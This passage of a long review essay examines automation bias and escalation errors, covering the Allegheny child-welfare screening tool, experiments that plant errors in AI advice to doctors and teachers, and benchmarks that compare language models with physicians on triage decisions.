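The same check gives weak evidence of commission errors. The false mandatory label, together with the inflated score that usually came with it, multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, just short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.02 against 0.01). When investigated, these families were less likely to end up with services than similar families. Both results are what one would expect if the label had caused unnecessary investigations, but they rest on the same 41 reports.

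### How often supervisors overrode the label

Published override rates range from 21% to 39%, so supervisors did not simply approve the tool's recommendations. De-Arteaga's figures imply that the hotline screened out 34% of the reports that carried the label. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a 61% agreement rate for December 2016 to November 2018, which means supervisors overrode 39%. Cheng and colleagues put the rate at 21%, but they counted children instead of reports and used corrected scores, so their figure includes children whose label never appeared.

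The rule made it harder to screen out high-scoring reports, but it may not have changed many decisions itself. Screening-in of these reports rose from 65% to 77%, but staff never saw the label on more than two-thirds of them, and they investigated those about as often as the labeled ones. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this is because the displayed scores were still mostly high, and because the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

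The second version of the tool, in late 2018, added a low-risk label, a change that matters for missed escalations. According to the county's 2024 account, a score of 1 to 12 sets the default to "screen out" if all the children are at least seven, and a score of 18 to 20 sets it to "screen in" if any child is under 16. In both cases the tool shows a label instead of a number. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do.

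During the fault, staff could investigate a report with a falsely low score without overriding the system. A low score can now come with a default of not investigating, which staff must override if they want to investigate. The finding that staff investigated 30% of the lowest-scoring reports may therefore not hold under the new rule. Cheng and colleagues saw a caseworker disagree with a low-risk label in the case of a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

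### Overrides and race

Critics of the tool worry that it sends investigators to Black families more often because their records are longer. Cheng and colleagues compared the hotline's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected shares of children screened in.

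| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The staff's overrides kept the gap far smaller than the tool alone would have produced, but about the same as before the tool was introduced. Part of the 17.9-point gap arises because more children would be investigated overall under the hypothetical policy of following the tool alone. When Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant, they still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone, compared with 9 for staff using the tool.

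The staff may have narrowed the gap without trying to. Nine of the 13 told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Black families have more of that contact on average, so correcting the scores for it narrows the gap even if nobody considers race.

A narrower gap does not show that the decisions were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy here depends on whether the child entered foster care or was reported again, and the decision to investigate affects both.

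The county's 2024 review is more favourable to the tool. It cites later research in which the racial gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. That research covers newer versions of the tool and makes a different comparison, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding of no change. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Colorado, which avoids the problem of comparing different years. The trial found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children. It measured the effect of having a score, whether the score was right or wrong.

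The county still uses the tool, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes civil rights complaints that lawyers filed for local families, alleging that the tool discriminates against people with disabilities. The US Justice Department has looked into the matter, but *The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), reported in July 2026 that the inquiry had produced no public findings.

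### The price of disagreeing

Some hotline staff using the Allegheny tool felt pressure to follow its score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, according to interviews cited in the county's review. Laboratory studies usually leave out this pressure and extra work, since participants can reject the advice with a click and without explaining why. On the job, disagreeing can also damage a person's standing or pay, or carry the legal risk that worried some radiologists.

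Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam tested how ignoring AI advice affects pay. According to Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025), participants in a laboratory either followed an AI's recommendation or relied on their own judgement, and managers then set their bonuses. Managers paid less to those who had departed from the AI, even when their decision turned out better. According to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, these participants had also put in more effort. The researchers conclude that fear of such penalties leads employees to rely on the AI against their own better judgement. Managers outside the laboratory, who know their staff's record, might be more forgiving.

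A simple calculation shows how a penalty could change decisions. Suppose that a good outcome earns a bonus of 100, that departing from the AI costs 20 whatever happens, and that either the worker or the AI is right. If the worker's chance of being right is p, overriding earns 100p − 20 on average and following earns 100(1 − p). Overriding pays only when

100p − 20 > 100(1 − p), or p > 0.6

Without the penalty, workers would do better to override the AI whenever they thought it was more than 50% likely to be wrong. A worker who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong will defer to it because of the penalty, and will be wrong more often than not.

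On a hotline, the same penalty would cause both kinds of escalation error. A worker who half suspects that a score is mistaken would let the investigation go ahead if the score is high and let the report drop if it is low.

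## Doctors given wrong diagnoses and teachers given wrong marks

The hotline staff got their wrong scores from a computer, and the radiologists, nurses and intensive-care doctors believed theirs came from one too. None of those studies gave a comparison group the same wrong advice from a human colleague, so their results can't show whether people follow bad advice because a machine produced it or because they tend to follow advice of any kind.

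Several experiments with doctors and teachers measure how accurate their answers are and how often they correct AI advice. Participants could not call a senior colleague or send a patient for a scan, so the experiments give no rate of missed or unnecessary escalation. They can show how far wrong advice changes the judgement that comes before escalation, which matters because a doctor who has accepted a wrong diagnosis has little reason to call anyone. They can also show whether people reject advice they doubt.

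### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of automation bias among doctors in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference sources and were free to use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

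Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, judging the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

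These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three clean cases, its 14.4-point loss in first-choice diagnoses came entirely from the flawed cases. Its loss on those cases would then be about 29 points, and its score about 62%. Some doctors never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a digest for practising doctors from NEJM Clinician. If the same share read each flawed recommendation, the loss among those who read it was about 41 points.

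As in the mammogram experiment, though, nobody worked without advice, so that loss combines the harm from the errors with the benefit of correct advice that the group given flawed advice missed. In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, access to the model raised doctors' scores by only two points. If correct advice helped the doctors in Pakistan equally little, nearly all of the loss was harm from the errors. But they had learned how to use a chatbot, and may have gained more from it when it was right.

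The trial also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have reduced the damage from the errors even though it did not prevent it.

The next-steps score is the part of the trial closest to escalation, but the overall percentage combines it with the other two scores. That percentage therefore doesn't show how often doctors who named the wrong disease still ordered the right test.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

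Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that misleading information from any source has the same effect. A referral letter that names the wrong disease, or a senior doctor who voices a guess too early, might lower diagnostic scores just as much. If so, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened in the trial. The remedy would also be different, because teaching doctors to distrust chatbots would not stop colleagues from misleading them in the same way.

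The trial did not test this, because no doctor in it received the planted errors from a human. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a trade summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, reports their broader argument that a model's biases don't automatically make it defective, and that researchers should ask whether a doctor and a model together reason better than a doctor alone. Testing that would also require a group of unaided doctors.

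Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the objection in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by keeping the wrong advice the same and changing only its stated source. They showed each of 1,339 schoolteachers across Greece one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers graded a student with four right answers, whose work deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The rest graded a student with only one right answer, whose work deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told about half of each group that the mark came from a colleague, and the others that it came from an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The table shows the average gap between that mark and the fair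 one.

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When marks were too harsh, teachers left a larger error in place if they thought it was the AI's rather than a colleague's. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% increase, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the colleague group's average of 1.38. The interval around that figure runs from about 8% to 36%. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%. Both calculations are defensible because a computer assigned the teachers at random.

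The lenient marks showed no significant difference, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In the researchers' combined model, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. That contrast looks less secure when the separate estimates are compared, because they differ by 0.41 with a standard error of roughly 0.28.

### What the label does and doesn't explain

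The Greek result answers part of the objection. When the exercise and the suggested mark were the same, attributing the mark to an "AI grading system" made teachers less likely to correct a harsh one, so at least some of their deference was specific to machines.

Going by the table, however, the AI label accounts for only 13% to 18% of the error that teachers in the AI group left in place. The objectors are therefore largely right about the size of the label's effect, at least for this task. A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 alone would have been 3 points out. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.38 points out on average, so they corrected a little over half of the error. The experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion, so some of the 1.38 may just be teachers' own strictness about a wrong fifth answer.

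It is harder to say why the label mattered. After entering their marks, the teachers rated the colleague or the AI on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability explains about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility about 47%. They analysed each quality separately, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. They conclude that teachers deferred because they thought the AI more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, with a smaller gap for harsh marks. These two claims are difficult to reconcile. The ratings also came after the mark, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged may have rated its source generously to be consistent, as some of Choudhury's nurses may have done with their trust scores.

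The effect was larger among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* quotes Megalokonomou calling this "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as statistically independent, although agreement between two opinions based on much the same evidence is weaker confirmation than it seems. So it would be wrong to assume as a general rule that professionals over-trust machines.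 In Greece, the same label had a clear effect in one direction of error, but the researchers could not detect an effect in the other.

A chatbot also differs from a colleague in ways a label doesn't capture, such as producing a fluent explanation for any answer, right or wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Among the public, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy the most when the AI was right (by about 13%) and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong (by about 21%). The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation came with bad advice. Medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did.

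That steadiness is at odds with the 14-point loss in Pakistan. The tasks were different, and wrong advice may sway doctors less when they can see a skin condition than when they must make a diagnosis from a written history. The baselines may also matter, because doctors given wrong advice can do much worse than colleagues given correct advice and still do about as well as they would have done alone.

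The Greek teachers also had an unusually easy task, because the list of right and wrong answers nearly gave them the correct mark. The researchers say this let them separate reluctance to override from uncertainty about the answer. A nurse with a misleading risk score has no such list to check it against. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment near the boundary between pass and fail. That would be closer to an escalation decision, because half a mark there changes what happens to the student.

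### Noticing an error without acting on it

To override wrong advice, a person has to notice the error and then act on it. Most of the studies so far record only the final decision, so they don't separate these two steps. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded both.

EduPanel uses a language model to score teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the program's score and its reasons, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers warned them that the program could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them. Without telling the raters, the researchers had replaced some of the program's scores with errors of at least two points, and they kept 26 of these errors for the analysis.

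The raters did notice something. Their agreement averaged 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for scores that were correct. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. In signal detection terms,

d′ = z(44%) − z(10%) = −0.151 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.1

and c is about +0.7. Their ability to tell good advice from bad was similar to that of Choudhury's mostly nursing group, and they leaned even further towards letting it pass. Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters objected to 29% of the errors of two points and 55% of those of four.

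However, the experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after a planted error, compared with 17% after a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without acting on it.

The raters had already given an independent judgement, so a rater who disagreed with a planted error and left the original score alone had overridden the program. Of the roughly 66 ratings they revised after a planted error, only about 11 moved towards the error and away from the reference answer, which is under 4% of the 312 ratings at risk. The errors may also have been easy to notice, because a score two or more points off will often be far from the rater's own.

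The study is more useful for showing that the apparent effect of the errors depends on how it is measured. Agreement ratings alone suggest that the experts missed more than half of the errors, while the final scores alone suggest that the errors hardly affected them. Both measures could matter in a hospital, because a doctor may privately doubt a diagnosis but leave it in the notes, and the next doctor to read them would not know about the doubt.

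### The cost of typing a correction

In EduPanel, overriding the program took no effort, because the rater's own score stood unless the rater changed it. More often, the program's answer stands unless somebody objects. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied what happens when objecting takes a little extra work.

The researchers showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions for 2020, but the researchers had written all the figures. The workers had to say whether each figure was right. Half of them only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to find the correct one and type it in.

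Workers who had to type a value flagged fewer figures and let more errors through, but the extra work also made them less likely to reject correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for workers' characteristics. Like the readers who recalled fewer women when they had AI, these workers seem to have become less ready to object without becoming worse at the task. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether missed errors or wrongly rejected figures do more harm.

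Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether the machine is right and another fix what the first group flags. This amounts to a referral upward, because a person with a doubt can pass the case on without solving it. By contrast, supervisors in Allegheny County had to record a reason to screen out a "mandatory" report, which is closer to having to type the correct value.

The experiment also tested whether an early impression of the machine lasts. The mammogram and intensive-care experiments both opened with correct advice to build trust. In this one, the first three figures were either all right or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how workers handled the other seven. Three tables may be too few to form an opinion. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help either.

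Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, and attitude predicted performance better than age or sex did. That finding depends on the design, because four of the last seven figures were wrong, which favoured workers who tended to object. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might well have been less accurate than the others if the software had been wrong one time in twenty. Fewer than half of the workers completed the survey on attitudes.

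People can miss errors they lack the knowledge to recognize. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but 31% of those where spotting the error required understanding the rules for classifying emissions. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have made them stop and check.

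### Warning lights and reminders

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for planted diagnostic errors. Seventy-two doctors with AI training each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw two extra cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The other was a rating for the particular case, shown with a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the verdicts of three language models from different families.

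The doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, although the comparison is loose because the chatbot and the doctors were different.

The trial tested the two cues together, so it's unclear which of them worked. The traffic light seems more likely, because it marks which cases need a second look. Skitka's "Verify" reminders appeared with every directive and did not help. But the light is also machine advice, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors who deferred to three other models instead of to ChatGPT.

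That works well when the researchers have planted the error, because the other models didn't produce it and are likely to disagree with it. But language models may share some of the mistakes they make on their own. In those cases the light would be green beside a wrong diagnosis, giving doctors more reason to trust it than if there were no light.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tried telling doctors who would be responsible for a mistake. They randomly divided Chinese hospital doctors into four groups, with 24 in each group in the final analysis. The doctors diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination and saw GPT-5.2's advice after each diagnosis. Before starting, three groups read a statement dividing responsibility between the doctor and the AI's developers, and prompts during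 the task repeated the message.

| Statement about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Doctor and developers equally responsible | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic" responsibility | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no difference. Sharing the responsibility equally seemed to make them less accurate, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The "dynamic" version, which reminded doctors of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, raised accuracy by 12.5 points. The groups were small. The advice was also the model's own, so part of the gain may have come from doctors accepting good advice more readily, and the figures don't separate that from better resistance to wrong advice.

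The system raised the question of revising a diagnosis only when the doctor's differed from the AI's. When the two matched, it moved on to the next case, so nothing prompted the doctor to reconsider if both had made the same mistake. Doctors are also least likely to think of calling somebody else in those cases.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin-diagnosis experiment, both physicians and members of the public deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The article doesn't give the size of the effect.

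*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) measured how susceptible student teachers at a Chinese university were to misleading AI advice. The study randomly assigned 240 of them to three groups and analysed data from 218. The student teachers read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteers in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed disengagement. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched those chosen by a panel of seven experts.

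One group answered, saw the AI's recommendation and then answered again. A second group saw the recommendation before answering, and a third worked without AI. Half of the recommendations were sound and half contained a deliberate error.

| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both parts of the misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
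| Correct after sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The third group, which had no AI, provides the baseline that the trials in Pakistan and Greece lacked. Yan's odds ratios imply that these students were correct about 51% of the time. Seeing misleading advice before deciding lowered accuracy by about 13 points. About 63 of every 100 answers in that condition were wrong, but about 49 would have been wrong without any advice. Students who decided before seeing misleading advice did about as well as students with no advice.

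The plan and the reason resemble the next step and the rating in the breast-imaging study, and here the two changed together. After misleading advice, students who had decided first chose the right plan 60.8% of the time, compared with 43.9% for those who saw the advice first. They chose the right reason 58.5% of the time, compared with 40.6%.

Deciding first might also make people cling to a wrong answer when the advice is good. The students showed little sign of it, with accuracy after sound advice only one point lower. But the confidence interval allows for a loss of about 12 points, and Yan does not claim that the two sequences are equivalent. The uncertainty matters because most advice from a usable system is sound. If m is the share of recommendations that are misleading, deciding first changes overall accuracy by

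16.2m − 1.0(1 − m)

percentage points, which is positive once m passes about 6%. With a loss of 12 points instead of 1, deciding first would help only if more than about 43% of the recommendations were misleading.

Some of the students' changes were probably second thoughts rather than responses to the AI. Yan reports that 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong after misleading advice, and 19.5% from wrong to right after sound advice. The students gave their first answers before seeing any advice, so those answers should have been about equally accurate in both conditions. But working backwards from the final figures using only these changes gives an initial accuracy of 63.8% in the misleading condition and 45.7% in the sound one. For the initial figures to match, about 18 answers in 100, added across the two conditions, must have gone from wrong to right after misleading advice or from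 right to wrong after sound advice. A neutral prompt to reread the scenario, which the other two groups received, might have produced some of the same changes.

Deciding first helped Yan's students more than Pesapane's radiologists in Milan, who barely benefited. The size of the errors may explain the difference. A suggestion one category away from a radiologist's own answer is easy to accept as a reasonable second opinion. The misleading advice in Yan's scenarios required students to abandon their whole interpretation of the classroom, and students who had just written that interpretation down probably found the advice easier to resist. Neither study varied the size of the error, so this explanation is only a guess.

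If this is right, deciding before seeing the AI's advice will protect best against the kind of mistake that intensive-care doctors mostly caught anyway, and least against a plausible rating slightly on the wrong side of a threshold. Deciding first is also difficult where software displays its score beside the chart all day. It is easier at a hotline, where a caseworker can recommend a decision before running the tool, as caseworkers in Allegheny County did.

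## People and language models judged on the same cases

The teachers, doctors and radiologists in these experiments all made the final decision themselves. When somebody asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, the model makes the escalation decision, and no professional sees the case. Researchers have begun to test how language models make such decisions, and one team had physicians judge the same cases.

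### Ten physicians and five models

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, took cases from posts on a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, messages from cancer patients, short vignettes that test clinical judgement, and medical exam and dermatology questions. For each case, physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions. Can the patient manage at home? Should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department? Does the patient need a test, a scan or a referral? The ten physicians had an average of 12 years' experience. Three of them read each case independently, and their majority vote was the reference answer, so each physician was judged against a majority vote that included their own.

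The study appeared in September 2026, when the models it used were between one and two and a half years old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B followed later that year. DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, came out in 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-5 series.

The first three columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers on the original cases. The last two are estimates for the question about a visit.

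| | Home care | Visit | Test or referral | Needed visits missed | Needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 85.4% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 96.4% | 93.4% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.4% | 92.7% | 92.5% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.7% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 70.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 16% | 22% |
| MedGemma-27B | 77.8% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 29% | 35% |

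The estimates combine each accuracy figure with the study's "balanced accuracy", which is the average of the share of needed visits that were recommended and the share of unneeded visits that were not. They assume that about 84.5% of the patients needed a visit. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the more common answer to each question applied to 83.8% to 85.5% of cases, and for visits that answer was almost certainly "yes".

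Llama's overall accuracy, 89.7%, is within a point of the physicians' 90.5%. But on these estimates it would call in about six in ten of the patients who could have stayed away, compared with one in ten for the physicians. Those errors hardly reduce its accuracy because few patients in the set could have stayed away. Its criterion c, the signal detection measure of bias, is about −1.3, a very strong leaning towards escalation, while the physicians' is about −0.2. MedGemma's c is near zero, but it separates the two groups of patients poorly, so it makes many unnecessary escalations and misses many necessary ones.

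Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that language models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do. By these estimates, four of the five models recommended unnecessary visits more often than physicians did. The fifth, GPT-4o, made slightly fewer errors of both kinds than a typical physician in the study.

### Rewriting the patient's words

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the cases without intentionally changing the medical facts. One kind of rewrite swapped the patient's gender, and another removed it. For the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages, a third kind made the patient sound more emphatic, and a fourth made the patient sound less certain. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

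Hedged wording in patients' messages caused unnecessary escalations in one case and missed ones in another. In the first, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians thought no test was necessary, and all five models agreed. When the patient used hedges such as "possibly spicy", all five models recommended a test or referral. In the second, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The physicians wanted to see the patient and order a test whichever way the message was worded. Four of the five models dropped both recommendations when the patient wrote "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect.

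Because a rewrite might accidentally change something that matters medically, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases on which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over the rewrites, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's largest fall was on visits, from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded unsure.

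The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence that they are harder to sway than the models. The researchers had kept only the cases on which the physicians were stable, so the physicians' accuracy could hardly fall. This filter removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. For example, swapping the patient's gender changed the physicians' majority answer about home care in 23% of cases. Different physicians read the two versions, so much of that is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. The falls for Qwen and DeepSeek are too large for the filter to matter much, but GPT-4o and the physicians are much closer than the averages suggest.

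### Two chatbots and the same 60 vignettes

The best-known result on chatbots and emergencies suggests the opposite. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, and the researchers made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race, gender and obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

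It assigned too low a level of urgency to 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) to see a doctor in a day or two. DHInsights (2026) describes one case in which it identified the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Its escalation did not match its rating, as also happened with the pilots after the false fire message.

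Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that searches medical sources before answering. OpenEvidence gave too low a level in 12.5% of emergencies. It made these errors only when the vignette described symptoms without objective data such as test results. It also declined to choose a level in 65 responses, none of them to an emergency.

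The two services differed on the emergencies, but much less on patients who could have stayed at home. OpenEvidence gave 68.0% of these patients too high a level of care, and ChatGPT Health did so for 64.8%. Because both sent most of the mild cases to a doctor, it would be misleading to call one service cautious and the other reckless.

The evidence about emergencies is also thin. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found in the published data that the 52% comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to four vignettes, which describe an asthma attack and a case of ketoacidosis, each with and without objective data. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors, and a physician who reviewed the benchmark for the paper did not agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. OpenEvidence's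 12.5% is likewise 8 of 64 responses.

### The form of the answer

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models current in early 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 series and Google's Gemini 3 series. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or read like a patient's message, and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could write freely. Two language models assigned each free-text answer one of the four levels. The table shows how often the models gave too low a level on the four emergency vignettes.

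| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's message | 21% | 50% |

When the six models replied to patients' messages in writing, they roughly reproduced the 52%, but none of the answers was reassuring. For ketoacidosis without test results, they typically named the condition, told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once and be seen the same day, and said to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders were told to score the main recommendation without its conditions, so many of these answers were scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". When the same models had to answer the same message by picking a lettered option, they always chose the emergency department.

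Asking for prose doesn't always make models look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and recommended it in all 25 when it wrote freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25, and two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The models produced a new answer in each format, so the design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it. The researchers also tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health, which may behave differently. On the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, though, ChatGPT Health made one error (25%), which is closer to the six models' results with letters than to its own headline figure.

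A single exchange is also an odd test of a chatbot. In about 60% of the written answers, the level of urgency depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The test ended before the patient could reply, whereas a nurse on a telephone line would ask and wait for the answer.

### Why neither direction is a general finding

ChatGPT Health over-escalated some cases and under-escalated others on the same benchmark, so neither "models over-escalate" nor "models under-escalate" describes it. Which error is more common depends on the mix of patients, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people consult it, of whom 50 have an emergency and 950 could stay at home. At the published rates, it would under-rate about 26 emergencies and send about 616 people to a doctor unnecessarily. If 900 of the 1,000 had an emergency, it would under-rate about 464 and send 65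 people to a doctor unnecessarily.

Other models clearly under-escalate. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) tested five small models that can run on a single computer. The models handled 400 invented episodes of healthcare office work, such as updating a record or replying to a patient. They could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a human. In some episodes the researchers removed a fact, added a contradiction or delayed a warning sign.

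The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, made an acceptable choice in 97% of the episodes with complete and consistent information, but it missed 32 of the 100 required escalations, although it had been told that missing one was worse than escalating unnecessarily. It made only about 4 unnecessary escalations in the 220 other episodes, so its criterion c is about +0.8, a strong leaning against escalating. The smallest model missed 97 of the 100. One of the researchers set all the reference answers without a clinician, so the exact rates are uncertain, but missing nearly every required escalation is a problem under any reasonable standard.

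When models failed to escalate, they often asked for clarification instead. On the episodes that required escalation, Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification 70% of the time and escalated 10%. Simple rules that searched the text for warning phrases reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24% across the five models, but they failed on every example in a separate test that worded the same warnings differently.

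### Each model has its own threshold

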